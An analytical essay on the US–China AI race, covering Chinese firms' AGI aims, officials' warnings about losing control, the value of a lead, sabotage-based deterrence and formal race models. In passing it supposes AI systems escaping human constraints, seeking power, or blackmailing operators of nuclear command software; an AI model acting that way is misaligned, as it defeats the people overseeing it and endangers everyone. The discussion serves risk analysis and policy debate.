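DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems devoted to building AGI, based on a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 described in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). Xiao Qian (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, says Liang and Tang Jie of Z.ai have since talked about AGI in public too. Moonshot also gives AGI as its goal.

Some companies go further and talk about recursive self-improvement. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thompson mentions a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without people.

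jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba is at least a partial exception. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's 2025 annual conference that AGI was now certain and only a beginning, and that AI would go on to surpass people and improve itself. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), an attendee's report, called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

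Such statements are weak evidence of what the companies are trying to do. Liang was talking to investors and Wu to a trade conference, and a company that promises AGI will probably find it easier to raise money and hire researchers. The companies' actions are more convincing. Moonshot trained the enormous Kimi K3 despite the chip shortage, and Chinese buyers have paid a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips. A company that only wanted a model good enough for factories and customer service could have avoided most of that trouble.

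A company can want AGI without trying to be the first to build it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, told Thompson that they see themselves as "fast followers". They expect the American companies to solve the problems of alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and security, and plan to build on the results. A fast follower wants the leader to keep going, so it would be odd to describe it as trying to win. It may still make the leader feel that it can't slow down.

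### Companies and the state

American politicians often treat the ambitions of Chinese companies as those of the Chinese government. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of three prominent researchers, warns against this because officials do not fully control Chinese companies, even though the companies work under pressure from the Party. Much of the money for AI is the companies' own. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, about six times the size of the national AI investment fund the government had set up a month earlier.

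China's AI developers and its government also want different things. According to Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, a developer of AGI is trying to automate most intellectual work, while the government has pressed employers to slow job losses. Their interests also clash over chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips rather than Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips had delayed the model. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. The officials' advice was bad for a company in a hurry, but it made sense for a government that cared more about becoming independent of American suppliers.

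People inside China's AI companies may not think of themselves as racing for China. Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level programs that make DeepSeek's models run efficiently, published a blog post in September 2026 that spread widely. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his own work within six months or a year, and regretted it. But he wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, because he thought a few companies would then keep it for a small minority. These are familiar reasons for racing, but his rivals are companies rather than countries. He is only one engineer, and he admitted to holding something back for fear of the censors.

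### The case for a different race

Many specialists think that the Chinese leadership is competing to use AI rather than to reach AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a technology that will help a huge number of industries. In Sheehan's view, Americans fit each new development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders have not decided in advance that AI is heading there. Thompson's summary is that China treats AI as one of many technological bets. This slightly understates AI's importance to China's leaders, because Sheehan also says that it is now "far and away the technology they care the most about".

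Klaassen and McDonald argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) that China may be years ahead in putting AI to work. It deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, has 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, and has DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals. They also argue that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most industries, and that the gains come from using it widely.

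Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Robots and automated ports mostly show that China is good at manufacturing and automation, which it was before anyone had a capable language model. Klaassen and McDonald also describe a university's "Agent Hospital" where AI doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy, but in the original research the patients were AI simulations and the 93% was a score on medical exam questions. The 260 hospitals are better evidence, though a hospital can install a model without using it much.

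Yang gives a version of the argument for Party readers in *Hongqi Wengao*. He describes AI as a tool of production rather than another kind of mind, and criticises the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. He argues that China's factories will supply the practical problems that drive better algorithms and chips. But he also calls dependence on foreign training chips a bottleneck, and complains that China is used to following paths others have opened when it should be leading. He sounds like someone who would like to be at the frontier and is making the best of what China has.

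In an essay that the newsletter Sinification translated as *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng predicts that America's "AI bubble" will burst. If it does, the country that spent less on a distant goal would have the advantage. But according to the newsletter's introduction, China may have its own bubble, because Xi hopes AI can fix all the country's problems.

### The case that China is chasing the frontier

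The main counterargument is that China already acts like a country that wants frontier AI but can't get enough chips. Its companies train the largest models they can, copy what they can't develop, and rent or smuggle the rest of their compute. A government with few chips would also have good reason to promote robots and factories, even if it privately wanted frontier AI.

The two races may not be separate. Qian finds that Chinese scientists increasingly see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, but they expect it to come gradually, through robots and feedback from the physical world, rather than from software that rapidly rewrites itself. Wu similarly predicted that superintelligence would connect directly to raw data from the real world. If they are right, a country that fills its factories with robots is also working towards AGI. Qian suspects that each country's idea of AGI reflects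 what it already has: chips in America and a robotics industry in China.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That fits the government's published plans, but it fits the companies less well. The government's priorities could also change quickly, as Stalin's did within weeks of Hiroshima.

### What if chips became plentiful?

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask what would happen if the United States dropped its export controls and Nvidia could supply as many chips as Chinese companies wanted to buy.

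| | If China mainly wants to use AI | If China is chasing the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Where most new chips would go | Serving customers, factories and public services | Training and research |
| Largest training runs | Would grow slowly | Would quickly approach American ones in size |
| Lag behind American models | Would stay about the same | Would shrink |
| Government policy on imports | Would keep steering buyers to Chinese chips | Would let companies import all they could |

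The first row is the hardest to check, because companies rarely publish how they divide their chips and can use the same ones for customers by day and research by night. The size of the largest training runs would be a better guide, because a country can spread AI through its economy with modest models and would train an enormous one only if it wanted to be near the frontier.

The last row has already been tested on a small scale. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 even after Washington allowed its sale again. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200, according to Fudan University. Nvidia's actual sales were modest, though that could have several causes.

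The H20 restriction fits a government that expects a long competition and is willing to slow its companies down now so that they depend less on America later. A government that expected AGI to decide the contest between the two countries in the next few years would take every chip it could get. The companies' behavior mostly matches the right-hand column. So the evidence so far suggests that plentiful chips would lead to larger Chinese models and a shorter lag, mainly because the companies want them, unless the government prevented it.

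### What officials say about the danger

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since at least September 2024, when they said in an official safety framework that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). In May 2026 they issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour.

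Xi has become more worried too. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) points out that in a speech to scientists in early July, he described AI's dangers as already happening rather than merely possible. Later that month he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. One of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech thinks he may be worried about AI behaving unpredictably. But an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggests that the Party gives "human control" a wider meaning, which includes preserving people's judgement and power. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree on the phrase but mean different things by it.

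In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He was most concerned about people using deepfakes and influence operations to damage social stability, and then about cyberattacks. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that he didn't mention human extinction. But he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. That fear would give him a good reason to want a Chinese model that can find the same weaknesses first. A security dilemma could start this way even if nobody in Beijing cared about AGI.

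The strongest warning came on 16 November, in an article by Qing Yuan (2026) in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later, so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

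jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) notes that people generally treat what *Qiushi* prints as a guideline for the Party. Others read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers read the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. Sheehan seems right about the language, which goes well beyond Chen's essay, but it is less clear how much the leadership meant by it. The warning is one sentence in a long article, and Qing gives much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to complaints about export controls.

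Qing wants firm red lines and human control, but he also wants companies to have room to experiment, and he does not call for slowing down. He suggests that countries start cooperating on uncontroversial matters such as weather warnings and disaster relief. Other establishment figures take a similar position. Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, wrote in the *Guangming Daily* that society needs AGI that people can govern. He thought that people chasing higher scores and people calling for a pause were both wrongly preoccupied with how far and how fast to go. Guangming Online (2026) reported that Fang Binxing, a senior computer scientist, would allow AI to improve itself as long as it did not approve its own evolution.

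This matches *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), which found that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to competition and technological progress. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" in autumn 2026 and shared the Global Times experts' suspicion of the calls to slow down.

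Chinese officials also have a more practical reason to leave it to America to slow down. Rapley argues that recursive self-improvement does not look imminent in China, so officials there tell the Americans that they are welcome to restrain their own systems if those frighten them. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, also thinks Chinese models are not yet dangerous. That may well be true, but it will not stay true for long, because Chinese models are only four to eight months behind American ones. A Chinese company will match Mythos, one of the two models that worried Chen, around March 2027, according to scaling01's projection.

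## How much would a state gain by being first?

At the present pace of progress, a lead of four to eight months over China gives the United States few advantages that China could not soon match. If AI systems took over AI research and sped it up many times, the same lead could amount to decades of progress at the present pace. Much of the case for racing depends on that possibility. But an advantage that large would also give the second-place state a reason to attack, and it would probably come from AI that people had little time to learn to control.

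### From months to decades

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) describes how a state could get what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Recursive self-improvement would soon produce superintelligence, which would supply billions of automated scientists who would make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Aschenbrenner compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

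*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a simple version of the arithmetic. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the company would get through a decade of AI development in a year. The table shows how much ordinary progress the leader would make before the follower reached the same starting point.

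| Lead | No speed-up | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | 100 years |

With a tenfold speed-up, the leader would need to be two or three years ahead to match the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of "mere months" could also be decisive. That would take a speed-up closer to fiftyfold, or a shortcut such as hacking that shut down the enemy's forces before anyone had built new weapons. The arithmetic holds only if weapons improve as fast as software does. Aschenbrenner expects robots to make this possible by building more robot factories, but building them could easily turn out to be the slow part.

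The gain also depends on whether the leading state could stop its rivals from using their nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state defeat its rivals in most conflicts but leave their nuclear weapons usable, from a "strategic monopoly", which would put the rivals at its mercy. Aschenbrenner expects a strategic monopoly. He imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for every missile that gets through.

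### What Anthropic thinks a lead would buy

Anthropic's May 2026 paper makes a more modest case that doesn't depend on either side winning outright. It starts from the prediction that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by about 2028. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and AI could do that work. Armed forces could start using a new AI capability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks. A lead would also tend to grow, because the companies with the best models would use them to build the next ones. But if the two countries were level, their companies would feel pressure to release models with less testing, and their governments would hesitate to regulate.

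Anthropic then describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped most chip smuggling and distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. While that lead lasts, other countries adopt American AI and help set the rules for it, which gives Washington more leverage over Beijing, including on safety. In the second version, Washington has done little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than America does, its hackers get into infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across the developing world.

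The link between an American lead and less repression is weak. China's government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance. Even in Anthropic's better scenario, it would have the best models of 2028 by 2030, so an American lead would delay automated repression in China by only a year or two. The lead might do more to limit repression elsewhere, if other governments bought American systems instead of Chinese ones and the American systems were harder to abuse.

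Anthropic's argument about rules is more plausible but vague. Anthropic doesn't explain which rules a lead of a year or two would settle, or why China would keep to them after catching up. The second scenario is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that having the best model matters most, because in that scenario China gains the upper hand with slightly worse models. The two countries don't agree to slow down in either scenario. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best if America is far ahead.

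### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let one nuclear power dominate another. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, but America still can't safely invade it or make it give up its weapons. Fearon thinks an America made far richer by AI would have the same problem.

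AI would have to provide either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would need to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligence couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in inland lakes. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could try smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities.

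Destroying all of a rival's warheads in a first strike would be hard. Suppose a country has 100 hidden warheads and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. The attacker would need 99.9% reliability to reduce that to about 10%. But the chances might not be independent. If all 100 warheads depended on the same command software, a single flaw could disable them all. Fearon proposes isolating that software more rigorously, but admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the software's operators.

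Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against being confident that it couldn't, but it doesn't help the case for racing. As Fearon points out, if superintelligence could do anything, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

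Fearon is more convincing about conquest than about smaller gains. He accepts that better AI could help a state take territory that its opponent wouldn't risk nuclear war over, and could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. New defences take time to build, so the state with the best AI might be able to act before others adapted. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons of their own to deter an attack.

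His argument applies equally to a Chinese lead. If American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, China could not conquer the United States by building superintelligence first, although Aschenbrenner writes that the free world's "very survival" is at stake. Taiwan would have much more to fear, as would anyone living under a government that bought Chinese tools of repression. These harms are serious, but they may not justify a large risk of losing control of AI.

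### What could erase the lead

A lead only helps a state if it lasts long enough to use. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported. When that period ended in June 2026, Chinese models were still months behind. Like Harjas, he worried even more that China would steal an AI that could do AI research, and might then use it with fewer precautions.

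Such a theft would shrink America's lead but might not end it. With about a tenth of America's compute, China could run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen AI researcher. The theft would also come too late if the leader needed only a few weeks to take the decisive step. So copying is a strong objection to the idea that America could hold a comfortable lead for years, but a weaker objection to the idea of a sudden breakthrough.

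Industry may matter more than either. A state with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories to make it and an army willing to reorganise around it, and Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whoever improves its defence industry most. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, similarly notes that broad technological and economic strength has often counted for more than particular weapons. China would be well placed in such a contest. By Aschenbrenner's own account, it added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A country with slightly worse AI but many more factories could end up stronger, unless AI soon became able to build factories too.

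### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs behind the calls to race. One is that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman conclude that anyone who holds both beliefs should expect a race to be disastrous.

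Trying to be first could lead to war, which reduces what a state can expect to gain. Suppose the United States launches a crash project to build superintelligence. If China can steal the results, it keeps pace and America gains little. Otherwise China faces permanent domination, and it might attack American data centres or chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. America could avoid this dilemma if China didn't understand the stakes, but then China wouldn't be racing. America could try to hide the project, but its size would make that hard. China might also hold off from attacking because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that America had no time to spare for safety.

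The same beliefs imply a high risk of losing control. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that no rival can respond in time, which leaves developers very little time to test whether they can control it. An AI that could defeat every other army would be catastrophic if it escaped. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

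Katzke and Futerman infer that each country would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. An agreement could therefore hold even if neither side could check the other perfectly.

The dangers follow from the two beliefs, but they aren't enough to show that racing is self-defeating, because racing can be very dangerous and still look like the better option. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. They count Chinese domination as equally bad as losing control, and accept that a government that cared only about its own survival would build superintelligence.

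Small changes would reverse the answer. America would do better to hold back if building also added more than a 10% chance of a ruinous war or coup, or if an agreement cut the chance of China building to below 10%. If America considered Chinese domination half as bad as extinction, and China had the same 10% chance of losing control, the 20% risk would count as 11%, about the same as the risk of building. So the two beliefs aren't enough for the argument, which also requires an estimate of how likely war is or some confidence that an agreement would work.

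The argument also depends on governments wanting only to be safe. A government that wanted to dominate others would be most tempted to build superintelligence when its rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", which goes beyond survival. Governments may also hold the two beliefs only weakly. A government might take superintelligence seriously enough to spend billions on it, but not enough to bomb a nuclear power over it. In that case a race could go on for some time without provoking an attack.

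### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also think a bid for dominance would invite attack, and they propose using that threat as a deterrent. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the AI company Scale AI when they published the proposal. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other would retaliate. If one state seemed about to gain a monopoly on power, or to lose control of its AI, others would sabotage the project, and because every state would know this, none would try for dominance.

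The saboteurs would start with spying and hidden interference, such as bribing staff to tamper with a model or making its chips fail more often. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this threat already exists, because nobody can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

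They think that to keep the standoff stable, states would have to agree not to fortify their data centres, build them away from cities, and make clear which projects would provoke an attack. States would also need inspections, so that nobody bombed a data centre that was only running chatbots. In the same volume as Fearon, Miles Brundage distinguishes a strike prompted by suspicion from a threat to enforce published safety standards. The threat is safer because the target knows in advance what it must not do.

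Deterrence would be hard without a clear line, and dangerous AI research, unlike a nuclear explosion, could look much like ordinary research. The first requirement for deterrence listed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, by ending Communist Party rule or China's status as a great power. China might not expect this until very late, or might expect it from a project that posed no such threat.

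Each side would also have reason to protect itself from sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that well-funded projects with state backing could become very hard to infiltrate, particularly if AI improved their security. That would leave only the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. But the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

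Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, wants governments to deter the attacks that MAIM relies on. He suggests they could defend their AI projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure rivals that they have nothing to fear. He also thinks China might not want to attack at all, since a fast follower gains from letting America go first. A leader that had superintelligence and wanted to remain the only state with it could also find a preventive attack appealing, as a way to stop a rival before it becomes too strong.

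The historical precedents for preventive attack are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the United States let its rival build nuclear weapons. They also cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, but it only delayed the programme. An AI company could recover faster than Iran did if it kept a backup of its model's weights elsewhere.

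There has been little sign since 2025 that the threat of sabotage is deterring anyone. Companies in both countries talk openly about recursive self-improvement, the kind of project MAIM should discourage. They may think they are still far from provoking sabotage, or they may not believe that any government would carry it out.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues combine these arguments in their October 2026 paper and describe three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The first is that the country that starts the race may lose it, perhaps to a rival that its crash programme provoked into competing.

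The second danger is war, which could start even if no one planned a preventive attack. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so each side might enter a crisis believing that it was stronger. Fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to use nuclear weapons, even if Fearon is right that the strike would fail. A weaker state might hand launch decisions to a computer so that it could still retaliate, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. The race would also make control of Taiwan more important, because of its chip factories.

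Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack to stop a rival's AI project. They think leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Disbelief may not prevent an attack for long, since about a month after their paper came out, *Qiushi* warned Communist Party readers about an intelligence explosion.

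The third danger, loss of control, could end in human extinction and would harm the winner of the race along with everyone else. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The survey is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the question also covered less capable AI and experts have a poor record of forecasting AI. But even if a government thinks loss of control is unlikely, the risk can outweigh much of what it hopes to win.

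Reducing one of these dangers can make another worse. A lead of 12 to 24 months would make the United States less likely to be overtaken and give its companies more time for safety work. But if AI research then became ten times faster, the same lead would be worth 10 to 20 years of progress, and China would have far more reason to attack. A lead of two months would alarm China less but leave almost no time for safety work.

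Safety research is a partial exception, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest giving away methods of keeping AI under control, just as the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The leader would lose little by doing this unless the same methods also made the rival's AI more capable.

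## Does racing make developers less careful in theory and in experiments?

In theory, racing makes developers less careful if precautions slow them down and a slightly faster rival would take most of the prize. But in formal models of an AI race, two self-interested rivals will both hold back under some assumptions. Experiments have added little so far. In one designed as an AI race, people tended to copy their rivals' risky choices, but everyone had a rival, so the experiment couldn't show whether racing made them take more risks.

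### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the first formal model of the problem. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

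Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader picks safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by picking slightly less than *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to it, since that is the chance that its AI works. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team is indifferent between winning and losing when

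*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *d*/*e*.

The leader picks this level, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. It would lose to the trailing team if it picked a higher level, and a lower level would add risk without any benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With *e* = 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance is 60%. When *e* = 1, the teams could get there from complete safety by taking turns cutting precautions. The trailing team cuts its safety to 0.79, which is enough to win. The leader cuts its own to 0.98 and is ahead again, so the trailing team goes down to 0.77. They continue until the trailing team has no precautions left to drop.

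The model is useful for showing that the leader takes more care when its lead is larger and when losing matters less to its rival. Its percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure capability or safety in the model's units.

The formula also implies, implausibly, that a disaster is certain when two teams are equally capable, even if they would hardly mind losing to each other. Equal capability makes *d* 0, and *s* is then 0 too, because in the model the team with even the tiniest advantage always wins.

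The assumption that safety work slows development matters even more. It is reasonable for some precautions, such as spending another two months on tests. But customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files, so competition can give a company a reason to do more of some kinds of safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism in economic models. Theorists often find this underinvestment, but their models are weak evidence that it happens because they usually assume the trade-off between safety and speed from the start.

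### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even their own. The second case is plausible because a company can know how many researchers and chips it has without knowing whether its approach will lead to powerful AI.

The table applies their formulas to a few cases. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is larger, capability matters more to the result relative to cutting corners.

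| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win when capability matters a lot. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races, which are more common than wins by weak teams.

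More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, for instance, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is known, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed team. A distant competitor such as Russia would therefore make no difference, and China might make little difference if another American company were closer behind the leader. China would matter if its enmity were much greater, but all teams in the model have the same enmity.

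### When luck plays a part

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a higher score only makes winning more likely. The size of the advantage depends on a number *m*, called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 88% of the time if *m* is 10 and 60% of the time if *m* is 2. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

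Luck makes close races much safer. If two equally capable states know each other's capability, the model gives a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. When *e* is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 78% if *m* is 10, 56% if *m* is 5, and zero if *m* is 2. In the last case, both states take every precaution because cutting corners would add too little to their chance of winning.

The effect of information also depends on luck. In one set of calculations with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, this knowledge makes the race safer, mainly because a state that can see it is far behind has no reason to take risks.

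It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one. That describes much of the progress in frontier models, but a race to superintelligence might depend on unpredictable discoveries.

They use the atomic bomb as an example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent far more, and its scientists kept their results secret. But scientists can publish less without taking fewer precautions. The physicists checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, although some still worried about it until the first test.

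Their other historical cases illustrate the model without testing it. They choose one case for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information. One is the race for intercontinental missiles, in which the United States wrongly thought it was far behind. They use it to show that secrecy can provoke a rival. The danger in that case was a rapid build-up of missiles, not a state failing to make its own technology safe.

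Two extensions to the model are relevant to AI. In the first, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, so each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and both take less care. In the second, autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, which makes a democracy less careful when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. That assumption may not fit China, whose leaders worry a good deal about losing control.

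### Racing or holding back

Governments may be choosing whether to race at all, rather than how careful to be. The table shows a state's payoff in a hypothetical two-state game if there is no disaster.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 6 | 0 |
| State races | 10 | 5 |

If either state races, a disaster also occurs with probability *p* and leaves both with −20. The expected payoff from racing alone is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 5 − 25*p*. A state that holds back while its rival races has an expected payoff of −20*p*.

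If *p* is 0.05, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives 8.5 instead of 6 against a rival that holds back, and 3.75 instead of −1 against one that races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 3.75 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back.

If *p* is above 4/30, or about 0.133, a state gets less from racing alone than the 6 it gets when both hold back. It then does best to hold back if its rival does, but it should still race if its rival races. The choice therefore depends on trust, as Katzke and Futerman argue about superintelligence. If *p* is 0.2, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If *p* is 0.5, a 19% chance is enough.

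The threshold also depends on how bad a government thinks a disaster would be. If it counted a disaster as −200, racing alone would stop being worthwhile once *p* passed 1.9%. So two people who agree about the chance of disaster can still disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has sliders that let readers try their own estimates.

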